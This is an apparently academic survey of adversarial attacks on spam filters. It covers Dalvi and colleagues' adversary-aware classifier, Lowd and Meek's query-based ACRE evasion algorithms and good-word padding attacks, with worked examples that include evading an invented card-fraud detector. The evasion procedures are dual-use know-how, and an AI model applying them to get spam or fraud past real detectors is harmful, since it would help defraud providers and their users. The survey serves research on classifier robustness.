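At the lowest penalty, naive Bayes misses 94 of the 481 spam messages when none are disguised. Against the Add Words spammer, it misses all 481, while the adversary-aware filter misses 93. The spammer had no reason to alter the 94 messages that naive Bayes already missed, so the adversary-aware filter seems to have caught nearly all the disguised messages and missed nearly all the unaltered ones.

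The Synonym spammer has fewer options and gets fewer messages through, but the adversary-aware filter also recovers less. It still misses 164 spam messages, or 34%. This figure is only roughly comparable with the 94 missed on untouched mail, because the paper reports a single result for untouched mail even though the filter represents text differently in the Synonym scenario.

Dalvi and colleagues present their main results as average utility per message, with a maximum of 1. With a penalty of 10 for blocking a legitimate email, the utility calculated from the counts for naive Bayes is 0.93 on untouched Ling-Spam and 0.66 under Add Words, compared with 0.94 for the adversary-aware filter under Add Words. At a penalty of 1,000, nearly all of the difference between the adversary-aware filter under attack (0.89) and naive Bayes without an attack (0.54) comes from one legitimate email that naive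 Bayes blocks. The recovery of several hundred spam messages is much stronger evidence for the method.

The attacks damaged naive Bayes more on Email-Data, where more than half the messages are spam. A filter that delivered all 789 spam messages and made no other mistakes would have an average utility of about −0.1, and naive Bayes's utility fell below zero under attack. The researchers report that the adversary-aware filter still identified a large percentage of the spam. It took less than 5 milliseconds per message on average in every scenario, whereas the Add Length spammer needed about 500 milliseconds to find each disguise.

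### Spam that the filter does not expect

The simulated spammer in these experiments is exactly the one in the filter's equations. He has the costs and payoff that the defender attributes to him, finds the lowest-cost disguise, and does not know that the defender has changed the filter. The experiments therefore show how well the defender can undo a disguise when the defender knows how the spammer chooses it.

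In the toy filter, a spammer who doesn't choose the lowest-cost disguise can still get through. Disguising the advertisement with "thesis", "meeting" and "regards" costs the spammer 2.0, more than twice the minimum. No optimal spammer would have created this message from another, as checked above, so the adversary-aware filter leaves its score at 1.1 below the threshold and delivers it. The spammer still profits because the payoff of 20 far exceeds the cost.

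The spammer can also get past the adversary-aware filter by sending the plain advertisement. An optimal spammer would never send it plain, because the ordinary filter blocks it and a worthwhile disguise exists. He also wouldn't disguise another message as this one, because the ordinary filter would still block it. The sum for P_A(x′|+) therefore has no terms, so the probability is zero and the adversary-aware filter classifies the advertisement as legitimate.

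On Ling-Spam, all 481 spam messages got past naive Bayes under Add Words, so the spammer must have had a worthwhile disguise for each of the 387 that naive Bayes had originally blocked. An adversary-aware filter that followed the equations exactly would deliver all 387 if the spammer sent them undisguised. The published error counts cover unaltered mail for naive Bayes but not for the adversary-aware filter. A provider could catch the undisguised spam by also blocking whatever naive Bayes blocks, but would then block the same legitimate messages as before. Dalvi and colleagues attribute the drop in false positives to the spammer being unlikely to send spam unaltered, which lets the defender trust legitimate messages that look like unaltered spam.

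In their 2005 good-word paper, Lowd and Meek object that the 2004 defence unrealistically assumes an attacker who has complete knowledge, plays an optimal strategy and doesn't know about the filter's adjustments. They write that it remains to be seen whether the approach works against "imperfect yet tenacious adversaries". The toy examples suggest that, for this defence, the assumptions about strategy and the filter's adjustments matter at least as much as the assumption of complete knowledge. After the filter changed, a spammer could mail himself the plain advertisement and discover at once that he no longer needed to disguise it.

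Incomplete knowledge usually hurts an attacker, but it could help him against the 2004 classifier. *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2008) gives an example in which a defender chooses between two classifiers with equal probability. Evasion is worth 5 to the attacker, and it costs him 3 to get past the first classifier and 6 to get past the second. If he knew he faced the first, he would disguise his message and gain 2. Since he doesn't know, the disguise that costs 3 has an expected value of 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, and the one that always works loses him 1, so he sends the message unaltered. Biggio and colleagues use the example to show that random choice makes a classifier harder to evade. But if the defender had used the first classifier with the 2004 adjustment, it would have let the unaltered message through, because the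 adjustment assumes a fully informed attacker, who would have disguised the message.

Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits in their list of future work. They note that real adversaries will often act suboptimally and may not know the exact form of the classifier, and that a real filter faces several spammers at once. Some attackers might deliberately cause false positives, while others might give up after being caught. The researchers expect people will always have to intervene regularly, because adversaries are resourceful and unpredictable. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2009), in *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems*, also find it rather unrealistic to model both sides as maximising expected utility, but use the framework anyway because it was the first of its kind.

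### Why repeated play does not settle

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for several rounds, using Ling-Spam and the Add Words spammer. After each round, the spammer trains a naive Bayes model to imitate the filter the defender just used, using that round's mail and the labels the filter gave it, which may be wrong. He then returns to his original messages and computes the best disguise for each against this imitation. The defender uses the same imitation to predict what the spammer will do and builds the next adversary-aware filter accordingly.

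The spammer's copy of the filter performed about as well as the original, which the researchers take as justification for letting him plan against the filter. The adversary-aware filter did significantly better than plain naive Bayes in every round. But the game never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's average utility alternated between two values.

The cause is a swing in the weights of the good words. Suppose that "thesis" occurs in 1% of spam and 7.4% of legitimate mail, which gives it a weight of −2.0. In the first round, the spammer adds it to most of his messages, so it occurs in, say, 80% of spam. The filter labels these messages as spam, and in the next model the weight of "thesis" is ln(80/7.4), or about +2.4. The spammer then pads with other words instead. "Thesis" is again rare in that round's spam, so its weight returns to −2.0 and he uses it again. (The paper describes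 the returning words as having high log odds, but the argument requires low ones.) The words he used in the meantime go through the same cycle one round later.

This cycle depends on each new model being trained only on the latest round, so the defender's training data no longer shows that spammers were using "thesis" two rounds ago. If the defender trained on equal amounts of mail from both rounds, the word would occur in about 40% of spam and have a weight of +1.7. The spammer would then have to look for words he had not used in either round, and the simple alternation would stop. Training on more rounds might only lengthen the cycle, though, because any word that spammers avoid for long enough will look innocent again. If the defender chose among classifiers at random, as at equilibrium in the related game of Dritsoula and colleagues, the attacker would have no single filter to plan against.

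Repeated play only partly addresses Lowd and Meek's objection. The spammer looks at the filter again after each round, but the defender still moves last and knows exactly which model the spammer planned against. The spammer never anticipates the defender's next adjustment. Dalvi and colleagues describe the next problem as finding the spammer's best strategy against an adversary-aware filter, then the best filter against that strategy, and so on. They call how far this can be solved analytically a key open question.

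### A later test with a less predictable attacker

Naveiro and colleagues ran the closest later test of the 2004 approach. They compared their own method with a game-theoretic filter that, like the 2004 classifier, assumes common knowledge. They built both filters for a simpler game in which the spammer can add at most one word. They used the 4,601 emails in the Spambase collection, 1,813 of them spam, and described each email by the presence or absence of 54 words. They trained on 75% of the emails, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

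To test the filters against an attacker the defender did not fully expect, the researchers varied his belief about how likely the filter was to classify each message as spam. The game-theoretic filter used one fixed value for this belief, while the researchers' filter allowed for a range. When the attacker's beliefs were close to the assumed values, the two filters performed similarly, and allowing for too much uncertainty made the researchers' filter less accurate. As his beliefs moved further away, the game-theoretic filter fell behind the researchers' filter, whose accuracy stayed above 0.89 throughout. This comparison favoured their method, because they had drawn the attacker's beliefs from the same family of distributions that their filter was built on. They therefore repeated it with uniform random errors, and their filter was again more robust, with an accuracy above 0.87.

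In a separate experiment with an attacker who behaved as expected, their filter did better on disguised mail than naive Bayes did on untouched mail, mostly because it blocked fewer legitimate messages. Dalvi and colleagues had observed the same effect, but this experiment used a larger collection and averaged over many splits. Naveiro and colleagues give the same explanation, that the spammer rarely sends a message unaltered. The spammer in the robustness test made random errors but still chose the best single word according to his mistaken beliefs. The test did not include a spammer who stops disguising his mail because he has noticed the new filter.

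## Finding a cheap evasion by queries alone: the ACRE problem

The 2004 game assumes that the spammer knows the filter's weights. Lowd and Meek's "Adversarial Learning" rejects this assumption as unrealistic, because in practice attackers have to learn about a classifier from some mixture of prior knowledge, observation and experiment. *Combating Good Word Attacks on Spam Filters* (2008) also objects to the assumption that the defender has perfect knowledge. Lowd and Meek address only the attacker's side. Their model has a fixed classifier and no defender, so the attacker faces a search problem instead of a game.

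Their attacker learns mainly through membership queries. He starts with one malicious instance, x⁺, one innocent instance, x⁻, and a cost function, a(x), which gives every instance a non-negative number for how much worse it serves him than the version he would most like to send. For example, a spammer with an account at the provider has an advertisement that the filter blocks, an ordinary email that it delivers, and an opinion about how much each edit weakens his pitch.

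### What the attacker has to find

Write c(x) = 1 if the classifier labels x malicious and c(x) = 0 if it labels x innocent. The minimal adversarial cost, or MAC, is the lowest cost of any instance that the classifier labels innocent:

MAC(c, a) = min a(x), over all x with c(x) = 0

The instances that achieve this cost are the instances of minimal adversarial cost, or IMAC:

IMAC(c, a) = {x : c(x) = 0 and a(x) = MAC(c, a)}

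In the toy filter, if each added word has a cost of one unit, the MAC is 2, and the IMAC set consists of the advertisement with "thesis" and either "meeting" or "lab" added. Unlike the 2004 spammer, the ACRE attacker has no payoff to weigh against the cost, so he looks for the evasion with the lowest cost, even if that cost is high.

The adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE) problem is to find a member of IMAC(c, a) with membership queries. Lowd and Meek call a set of classifiers *ACRE learnable* under a set of cost functions if one algorithm can do this for every classifier and every cost function in the two sets, using a number of queries polynomial in

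- n, the number of features,
- size(c), the length of the classifier when someone writes out its parameters digit by digit,
- size(x⁺, x⁻), the length of the two starting instances written out in the same way.

When finding the exact minimum is too hard, they accept an instance whose cost is within a constant factor k of it:

k-IMAC(c, a) = {x : c(x) = 0 and a(x) ≤ k · MAC(c, a)}

A set of classifiers is *ACRE k-learnable* if some algorithm always finds a member of k-IMAC(c, a) with polynomially many queries. In the toy filter, the version with "meeting", "lab" and "regards" has an adversarial cost of 3, so it belongs to the 1.5-IMAC set.

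These definitions limit only the number of queries, so an attacker who sends a few hundred messages counts as efficient no matter how long the computation takes. The definitions also depend on the size of the classifier. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* points out that size has no clear meaning for a classifier without a fixed list of parameters, and replaces it with the number of steps a binary search needs to reach the desired accuracy.

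How hard the problem is also depends on the cost function. If every instance costs the same, the attacker doesn't need a single query, because x⁻ is already optimal. Lowd and Meek mostly study linear cost functions, which charge for each feature in proportion to how far it moves from a base instance xᵃ, the one the attacker would most like to send:

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Every aᵢ is greater than zero. For a spammer, xᵃ is the email with the best sales pitch, and removing the product's name would cost more than removing most other words. In a *uniform* linear cost function every aᵢ is 1, so with yes-or-no features the cost is the number of words the spammer changes.

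### Why this is not ordinary learning

An attacker might use existing theories of how to learn a classifier to copy the filter and then study the copy. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes two such approaches. In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Valiant introduced in 1984, the learner receives correctly labeled examples drawn at random from a fixed distribution. It succeeds if, with high probability, its hypothesis misclassifies only a small share of that distribution. In the second approach, which Lowd and Meek call active learning, the learner can ask questions, such as how an instance it has made up is labeled.

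An ACRE attacker does not need to know the whole boundary between the two classes, because his success depends on the cost of the one instance he ends up with. He constructs the instances himself, so they are not drawn from a distribution.

One of Angluin's examples shows how much these goals can differ. Suppose a rule picks out exactly one of the 2ⁿ strings of n zeros and ones. To identify it, a learner who asks about one string at a time may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries, because each "no" eliminates only one string. A PAC learner needs a number of random examples that grows only linearly with n, because the special string is either common enough to turn up soon among the examples or so rare that a hypothesis that gets it wrong is still approximately correct. But an attacker may want that rare instance, such as a padded advertisement that the filter lets through.

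In other cases the attacker has an easier task than an active learner. *Query Strategies* compares their tasks using the set of classifiers consistent with all the answers so far. The active learner tries to minimize disagreement among these classifiers. The attacker can stop once he has one instance that is a cheap evasion under all of them, even if they disagree about almost everything else.

### Filters that are logical rules

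Lowd and Meek begin with classifiers that apply a logical formula to yes-or-no features. In general, these are not ACRE learnable under most interesting cost functions. For example, a formula of length proportional to n can express a classifier that labels only two instances innocent, x′ and x″. The attacker starts with x″, but x′ is the lowest-cost evasion. He learns nothing useful about x′ from a query unless he happens to submit x′ itself, so he needs either a lucky guess or an exponentially long search.

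Accepting a cost within a factor of 2 of the minimum would not help the adversary. Suppose there are 20 features, each change costs one unit, and x″ differs from his preferred instance in all 20. If x′ differs in fewer than 10, then x″ costs more than twice the minimum, and he has to find x′ among more than 430,000 candidates. Each additional feature roughly doubles that number. The example can't be used directly as a defence, because a filter that delivered only two possible messages would block nearly all legitimate mail.

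Simpler formulas are easy to attack. A conjunction labels an instance malicious if it meets every one of a set of conditions. For example, a filter might block messages that contain "pills" and "discount" but not "thesis". The attacker starts from a blocked message and reverses one feature at a time. If he removes "pills" and the message gets through, "pills" is one of the conditions. If he removes "today" and the message is still blocked, "today" is irrelevant. After n queries he knows the whole formula and can evade it by breaking the cheapest condition. A disjunction, which blocks any message that meets at least one condition, can be learned the same way, starting from the innocent instance.

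The attacker can also evade a filter that blocks every message containing both words of any forbidden pair. He submits each possible pair as its own message, which takes 499,500 queries for 1,000 words. Lowd and Meek generalize this to groups of k words from a vocabulary of n, which takes on the order of nᵏ queries. The attacker then finds the cheapest evasion by searching through all the innocent instances offline. That search could take exponential time, but it needs no more queries, and the ACRE problem limits only the number of queries.

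### Continuous features: one feature is enough

The main results concern linear classifiers, which label x malicious if w·x > T. Lowd and Meek first consider features that can take any real value. The attacker estimates the features' relative weights and uses them to choose the change with the lowest adversarial cost.

His first step is to find a *sign witness* for some feature f. This is a pair of instances, s⁺ and s⁻, that have different labels and differ only in f. Because the first scores above the threshold and the second does not,

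w_f · (s⁺_f − s⁻_f) > 0

so the pair reveals whether the weight of f is positive or negative. The subroutine FindWitness gets such a pair by starting at x⁺ and changing its features one by one to match x⁻. The label has to change somewhere along the way, and the instances just before and after that change are the witness. This takes at most n queries.

An invented card fraud detector shows the remaining steps. It adds 2 points for every $100 a customer spends on electronics in a day and 3 points for every $100 spent on gift cards, and it blocks the card above 20 points. A thief wants to spend $800 on electronics and $400 on gift cards, which scores 28. He doesn't know the weights, but he has seen the detector accept $200 of electronics with $100 of gift cards. Giving up $100 of electronics adds 1 to his cost, and giving up $100 of gift cards, which are easier to resell, adds 2.

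FindWitness lowers the electronics to $200, and the detector accepts the purchase. Electronics therefore have a positive weight. Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number would not change any label, so the thief can set this weight to 1 and measure everything else against it. He finds by binary search that the detector accepts up to $400 of electronics when the purchase includes $400 of gift cards. He then moves $100 below that limit, to a point whose gap is 1 in his new units.

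From this point he adds gift cards until the detector blocks the purchase, which happens after about $67. Two thirds of a unit of gift cards therefore has the same effect as one unit of electronics, so gift cards have a weight of 1.5. With more features, he would return to the same point and repeat this line search for each one, doubling the size of the change until the label switches and then narrowing it by binary search.

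The thief can now see that electronics give him 1 unit of progress per unit of cost, while gift cards give him 1.5/2 = 0.75. He should cut only the electronics, by $400, at a cost of 4. Cutting only gift cards would cost 5.3, and any mixture would fall in between.

The same holds for any number of features. Closing a gap of g by changing feature i alone costs g · aᵢ/|wᵢ|, and the cost of a mixture is a weighted average of these amounts. No mixture can therefore be cheaper than the best single feature:

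MAC = gap(xᵃ) / max (|wᵢ|/aᵢ)

The attacker's estimated weights are slightly off, so he may pick a feature that is only nearly the best, and his last line search is also approximate. He can make both errors as small as he likes, so linear classifiers with continuous features are ACRE (1 + ε)-learnable under linear cost functions for any ε > 0 (Theorem 5.2).

One practical difficulty is that some features may have no weight at all, and a search along them would never end. The attacker can give up on a feature once its weight, relative to the one he set to 1, must be smaller than the smallest ratio between any two feature costs, because it then cannot be the best one to change. (The printed algorithm uses the smallest cost instead of the smallest ratio, which is the same only if the highest cost is 1.)

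The number of doublings also explains why size(c) appears in the definition of ACRE learnability. If one weight is a million times another, a line search may need about 20 doublings, and writing down the two weights takes correspondingly more digits. *Query Strategies* shows the total number of queries as proportional to n times L, where L is the number of steps in a binary search. Narrowing a thousandfold range of possible costs to within 10% takes 7 steps.

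The theorem assumes that features can take any real value. Suppose the thief's preferred purchase had scored 38 points, with the same $800 of electronics but more gift cards. He would have needed to remove 18 points, and electronics account for only 16, so the formula would give an electronics spend of minus $100. A real thief would cut electronics to zero and then buy fewer gift cards, so changing a single feature would no longer be enough.

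### Why words are harder

A word is either in a message or not, which rules out the line search. The attacker cannot add a fraction of a word to see how close the message is to the threshold. He can learn about a word's weight only by finding a combination of other words that puts the message so close to the threshold that adding or removing that one word changes the label.

Lowd and Meek prove in Theorem 5.3 that with yes-or-no features, it is NP-complete to decide whether a feature has any sign witness. Their proof uses the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target. They turn each number into the weight of a feature and the target into the threshold, then add one more feature with a weight between 0 and 1.

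Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 9, the target is 12, and the extra feature has a weight of 0.5. The features worth 3 and 9 add up to exactly 12, which the classifier accepts. Adding the extra feature raises the score to 12.5, which it rejects, so these two instances are a sign witness. With a target of 11, there is no sign witness, because the possible sums jump from 9 to 12 and adding 0.5 never changes the classification. A sign witness for the extra feature therefore exists exactly when the subset sum problem has a solution.

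The theorem concerns computing time and applies even to someone who knows all the weights, so it does not by itself prove that an attacker needs exponentially many queries. The attacker also does not have to settle the question for every word. He can ignore any word that has no sign witness, because changing it never changes a label.

### Getting within a factor of two

Lowd and Meek's algorithm for yes-or-no features, FindBooleanIMAC, does not try to estimate weights. It starts from the innocent instance x⁻ and makes it steadily cheaper. A "change" here means any feature in which the current instance differs from the attacker's preferred one. The algorithm repeats two steps:

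1. Undo each change in turn. If the classifier still labels the instance innocent, leave the change out. Otherwise, restore it.
2. Replace each pair of changes with a single change that the instance does not yet contain. If the classifier still labels the instance innocent, keep the replacement. Otherwise, reverse it.

Each successful step lowers the cost by one unit. The algorithm stops when it has gone through both steps without success.

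Suppose the spammer who faces the toy filter has discovered that the advertisement gets through with "meeting", "lab" and "regards". Their combined progress is 3.2, against a gap of 3.0, at a cost of 3. The spammer doesn't know these numbers and sees only whether each message arrives:

| Words added to the advertisement | What the spammer is trying | Progress (hidden from him) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
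| lab, regards | drop "meeting" | 2.0 | blocked |
| meeting, regards | drop "lab" | 2.1 | blocked |
| meeting, lab | drop "regards" | 2.3 | blocked |
| regards, thesis | swap "meeting" and "lab" for "thesis" | 2.9 | blocked |
| meeting, thesis | swap "lab" and "regards" for "thesis" | 3.2 | delivered |
| thesis | drop "meeting" | 2.0 | blocked |
| meeting | drop "thesis" | 1.2 | blocked |
| lab | swap both words for "lab" | 1.1 | blocked |
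| regards | swap both words for "regards" | 0.9 | blocked |

After nine queries he has a disguise with a cost of 2. In this small case he can be sure it is optimal, because he has tried every version with a single added word. He still doesn't know whether "lab" or "regards" is the stronger word.

The algorithm does not always reach the optimum. Suppose the gap is 3.0 and the spammer starts with three words worth 1.1 each, while two other words are worth 1.6 each. He can't drop a word, because the remaining two give only 2.2. He can't replace two of them with one stronger word either, because 1.1 + 1.6 is only 2.7. He stops at three words, although the two stronger words would have closed the gap.

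Theorem 5.4 guarantees that the final disguise never has more than twice the minimum number of changes. To see why, suppose the best disguise has m changes and the algorithm has reached one with more than 2m, none of which it can undo. For simplicity, assume the two disguises share no changes. Together, the m changes of the best disguise close the gap between the original instance's score and the classifier's threshold, so the strongest of them closes at least 1/m of that gap.

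The longer disguise contains m separate pairs of changes, with at least one change left over. If every pair closed at least 1/m of the gap, the pairs would together close all of it, and the algorithm could have undone the leftover change. So at least one pair closes less than 1/m. The algorithm could replace that pair with the strongest change from the best disguise and still evade the classifier, so it would not have stopped. If the two disguises share some changes, Lowd and Meek set these aside and apply the argument to the rest.

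Each round takes at most on the order of n³ queries, and there are at most about n rounds because every round except the last lowers the cost. Linear classifiers with yes-or-no features are therefore ACRE 2-learnable under uniform linear costs. In *Classifier Evasion*, a paper on open problems in the field, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues still describe this as the only known result for classifiers outside the convex-inducing family.

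The proof works only if all changes cost the same. With the per-character costs from the 2004 game, a spammer who started with "thesis" and "meeting" at a cost of 1.3 would get no further. To reach the cheaper disguise, "thesis" and "lab" at 0.9, he would have to swap "meeting" for "lab", and the algorithm never tries replacing one word with one other. He could add that step, but the guarantee would not follow automatically. When costs differ, finding the cheapest disguise is a knapsack problem even for a spammer who knows every weight.

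### The test on Hotmail messages

Lowd and Meek tested the method on two spam filters, one naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy. They had trained both on 500,000 Hotmail messages that volunteer recipients had labeled as spam or legitimate. The filters used almost 290,000 yes-or-no features. According to Lowd and Meek's good-word paper, which uses the same data, these features included words from the subject and body and properties of the message headers, and each occurred at least 10 times in the training data.

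The researchers set both thresholds so that the filters blocked 10% of the legitimate mail in the test set. They attributed part of this high rate to inconsistent labelling. A provider would presumably want to block far less legitimate mail, but that would make spam easier to disguise. When Lowd and Meek briefly tried a rate of 5% for the good-word paper, the filters were more vulnerable.

Of the 290,000 features, the simulated spammer could use only those on one of three lists: a dictionary of 23,000 English words, the 1,000 English words most common in the training data, or 1,000 English words chosen at random. The adversarial cost was the number of words he added or obfuscated. In each run he started from one spam email and one legitimate email and first looked for a sign witness. For this step only, he could change anything in the body of either message.

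Testing every pair of changes against every unused word would take too many queries. With 20 changes and a list of 1,000 words, one round could take about 186,000. The researchers therefore had the spammer remember which changes could no longer help, divide his changes into pairs, and test only those pairs, since at least one must be average or worse. These shortcuts preserve the factor-2 guarantee.

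They ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list. The cost ratio in the table is the cost of the spammer's disguise divided by the MAC, which the researchers computed from the filter's weights:

| Filter and word list | Cost, median / maximum | Cost ratio, median / maximum | Queries, median / maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, dictionary | 23 / 723 | 1.136 / 1.5 | 261,000 / 6,472,000 |
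| Maximum entropy, dictionary | 10 / 49 | 1.167 / 1.5 | 119,000 / 646,000 |
| Naive Bayes, common words | 34 / 761 | 1.105 / 1.5 | 25,000 / 656,000 |
| Maximum entropy, common words | 12 / 72 | 1.108 / 1.5 | 10,000 / 95,000 |
| Naive Bayes, random words | 31 / 759 | 1.120 / 1.5 | 23,000 / 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy, random words | 12 / 64 | 1.158 / 1.5 | 9,000 / 78,000 |

The disguises were much closer to optimal than the theorem requires. In every setting, more than half of them cost at most 17% more than the minimum, and the worst cost 50% more, as when a spammer uses three words where two would do. These ratios appear to compare each disguise's cost with the lowest cost possible using the same word list, so they leave out the extra cost of having worse words to choose from. When the spammer switched from the dictionary to the list of common words, the median cost for naive Bayes rose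 from 23 to 34, but the median ratio fell.

Naive Bayes needed longer disguises and more queries than maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek explain that their maximum entropy filter had more words with large weights, so a spammer could get past it with fewer changes and then had fewer to try removing. The spammer modeled in 2004, with a payoff of 20 and a cost of one unit per word, would have sent the advertisement unaltered rather than use a 23-word disguise. That payoff was arbitrary, but the example shows that a nearly optimal disguise can still be unprofitable.

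These figures exclude the runs in which the spammer never found a sign witness (16.3% for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy). In those runs, features outside the message body had too much influence on the label. Lowd and Meek expect that a real spammer could get around this by adjusting the subject line and a few other properties he could guess, or by starting again from a different pair of messages, but they did not test either approach.

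On the poster for the paper, Lowd and Meek conclude that the algorithms are practical and suggest that spammers could send their queries in parallel. At one message per second, the median attack on naive Bayes with the dictionary would take three days, and the longest would take 75 days. With the random words, the median attack on maximum entropy would take two and a half hours. Lowd and Meek say they designed the algorithms to be general and easy to analyse, and that an attacker who knows something about email could succeed with far fewer queries.

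### Known features, free queries and a fixed filter

Lowd and Meek acknowledge that letting the attacker query any point in the feature space is an idealisation. The attacker has to know which features the classifier uses and be able to build an object with exactly the feature values he wants. Angluin had raised a similar problem for learning programs that consult an expert. A program that analyses X-rays of possible tumours might need an expert's judgement on a particular combination of features, but it would first have to produce a realistic X-ray that shows them.

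Nelson and colleagues add that many different emails can have the same list of features, and that some lists correspond to no real email. This is a mild problem for word features, since a spammer can put almost any set of words into a message. The Hotmail experiment also shows that a spammer can do well with a small part of the feature list. Header features may be a bigger problem, because the spammer may be unable to set them as he likes, and they may have caused many of the runs without a witness.

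The definitions also set no limit on queries beyond requiring that their number be polynomial. Nelson and colleagues treat the number of queries as a second quantity the attacker wants to keep low, because more queries take more resources and arouse more suspicion. He can open several accounts or send his queries slowly, but both take extra effort. In the Hotmail attack, the spammer would send tens or hundreds of thousands of versions of the same message that differ by a few words, and a provider could look for this pattern. Lowd and Meek ask what an attacker could learn by observation alone if any test query were too expensive, but leave the question open.

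In ACRE, an attacker might hide his intentions by starting from a malicious instance other than the one he wants to send. Nelson and colleagues dropped this separate starting instance in their 2010 version of the problem. *Query Strategies*, the longer account, notes that an attacker who builds all his queries around the intended attack makes his plan much easier to infer. It sets this risk aside because it aims to find the best possible attack rather than a realistic one.

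The classifier must also give the same answer every time. If a randomized filter happens to deliver a message it would usually block, FindBooleanIMAC will accept the change and continue from a disguise that usually fails. The attacker could repeat each query and take the majority answer, but this takes more queries. According to *Classifier Evasion*, nobody had yet shown whether randomized classifiers are provably harder to evade.

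Finally, the ACRE problem assumes that the filter does not change during the attack. Lowd and Meek ask whether what an attacker learns about a classifier will still be useful if the provider retrains it often. During a three-day attack on a filter retrained every night, some of the answers would describe a filter no longer in use. But retraining can expose the provider to a different attack if the new training data include the attacker's queries. Nelson and colleagues point out that if the provider labels all of these queries as malicious, the new filter may stop the evasion but block a large amount of legitimate mail, because many of the queries looked innocent.

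## Good-word attacks on statistical spam filters

Spammers were padding their messages with innocent words before anyone published a formal model of it. In *So Far, So Good* (2003), Paul Graham, a programmer who had helped to popularise Bayesian filters, described spammers adding either random dictionary words or long passages from books or news articles. He thought that neither worked well. Most random words had never occurred in his mail, so his filter treated them as neutral, and the borrowed passages didn't look much like the email he received.

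The practice was nonetheless common. Graham-Cumming's *Novelty, Trends and Questions* found some kind of trick in about 80% of 28 million spam messages that the security company Sophos had collected between July 2003 and April 2004. Spammers often hid good words from the reader, but not from the filter, by writing them in white text on a white background.

### Random words and common words

John Graham-Cumming wrote POPFile, a free naive Bayes filter that users train on their own mail. At the 2004 Spam Conference at MIT, he presented two attacks on it, which he later summarised in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). In the first, he added random words to a short spam message without getting any feedback, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the second, he included a web bug, a remote image that loads when someone opens the message, so the sender can see that it arrived.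 He sent 10,000 versions to a single user and trained a second Bayesian filter on the results, which gave him a small set of words that could get spam past POPFile.

The words were specific to the victim, Graham-Cumming himself. A participant in the online discussion *spam classification breaker* noted that "Berkshire" and "Marriott" counted as innocent in Graham-Cumming's filter but not in the participant's own, and guessed that Graham-Cumming had once attended a conference there. A spammer can also find such words without test messages. Graham-Cumming (2004) reports in *spam classification breaker* that around 40% of the uncommon words near his email address on the web were "pure ham", meaning that they strongly indicated legitimate mail. This method worked less well than the web bug, and a spammer would still need a separate list for every recipient.

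Later in 2004, Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tested whether common English words would work better than random ones. They added between 10 and 400 words to a two-line advertisement for anti-spyware software, making 1,000 versions for each length. They drew the words from either a dictionary or a list of common English words with some spammy ones removed. They tested the messages against two free filters, CRM114 and SpamBayes, trained on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages from public collections.

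SpamBayes can label a message as spam, legitimate or unsure. Its labels for each set of 1,000 messages were:

| Words added | Dictionary words: spam / unsure / legitimate | Common words: spam / unsure / legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 999 / 1 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 / 0 |
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

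Common words had the same effect at about a quarter of the length. Graham-Cumming later wrote that 50 common words were enough to get past SpamBayes, but at that length the filter nearly always labelled the message "unsure". CRM114 caught every message in both tests, and common words made its median score more spam-like. Wittel and Wu suggest that it found suspicious sequences among the added words. CRM114 uses patterns of several words, and common words in random order can form combinations that people rarely write.

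The SpamBayes result may not apply to a filter trained on one person's mail. Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, objected that the test message had only a sender and a subject line, while a real email has much more header information that the filter can use. According to conference notes on the Apache Software Foundation's wiki (2004), one of the researchers explained that the spam and legitimate mail came from different collections, so the headers would have revealed which messages were spam.

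When Meyer repeated the test with public mail, SpamBayes labelled 781 of the 1,000 messages as legitimate after he added 100 common words to each. When he trained it on his own mail, it labelled none of them as legitimate, even with 400 words added, although it often labelled them "unsure". This result comes from one person's mail, but it fits Graham-Cumming's finding that the best words for getting past a filter differ between users.

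### Choosing words without feedback

In their 2005 paper on good words, Lowd and Meek measured these attacks on a larger scale, using the global naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters they had trained on Hotmail messages pooled from many users. To compare the two filters, they rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights total −1 would then get half of the blocked spam through. Most of their results are estimates, made by dividing 1 by the average strength of the words on a list to find how many a spammer would need.

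In a *passive* attack, the spammer gets no feedback from the filter. Lowd and Meek tried three ways of choosing words:

- A **dictionary attack** uses random dictionary words.
- A **frequent word attack** uses the most common words in a collection of ordinary English.
- A **frequency ratio attack** ranks words by how common they are in ordinary English relative to how common they are in spam, and uses those with the highest ratios.

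They used Reuters news articles from 1987, written and spoken British English, and 1992 messages from the Usenet discussion network as samples of ordinary English. They assumed that a spammer could not easily get other people's legitimate email. They took their spam, which is easy to get, from a public archive for April 2004.

Adding random words to spam made it easier to detect. On average, 132 random words raised a message's naive Bayes score by 1, which doubled the median message's distance from the threshold. The same effect took 555 words with the maximum entropy filter. Spammers were already inserting random words, so an obscure dictionary word had become more likely to occur in spam than in legitimate mail, where people use a narrower vocabulary. Graham had expected random words to make little difference either way.

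The other two methods lowered the score. The table gives the number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam through:

| Source of ordinary English | Frequent words: naive Bayes / maximum entropy | Frequency ratio: naive Bayes / maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 1,350 / 1,420 | 112 / 735 |
| Written English | 1,920 / 2,110 | 133 / 305 |
| Spoken English | 1,470 / 1,040 | 159 / 256 |
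| Usenet | 898 / 845 | 257 / 149 |

Words that are frequent in legitimate email are weak choices for this attack because many of them are also frequent in spam, which leaves their weights close to zero. Ranking words by the ratio of their frequency in legitimate email to their frequency in spam corrects for this, and closely resembles how naive Bayes calculates its weights. A spammer who had the filter's training data and settings could reproduce those weights exactly.

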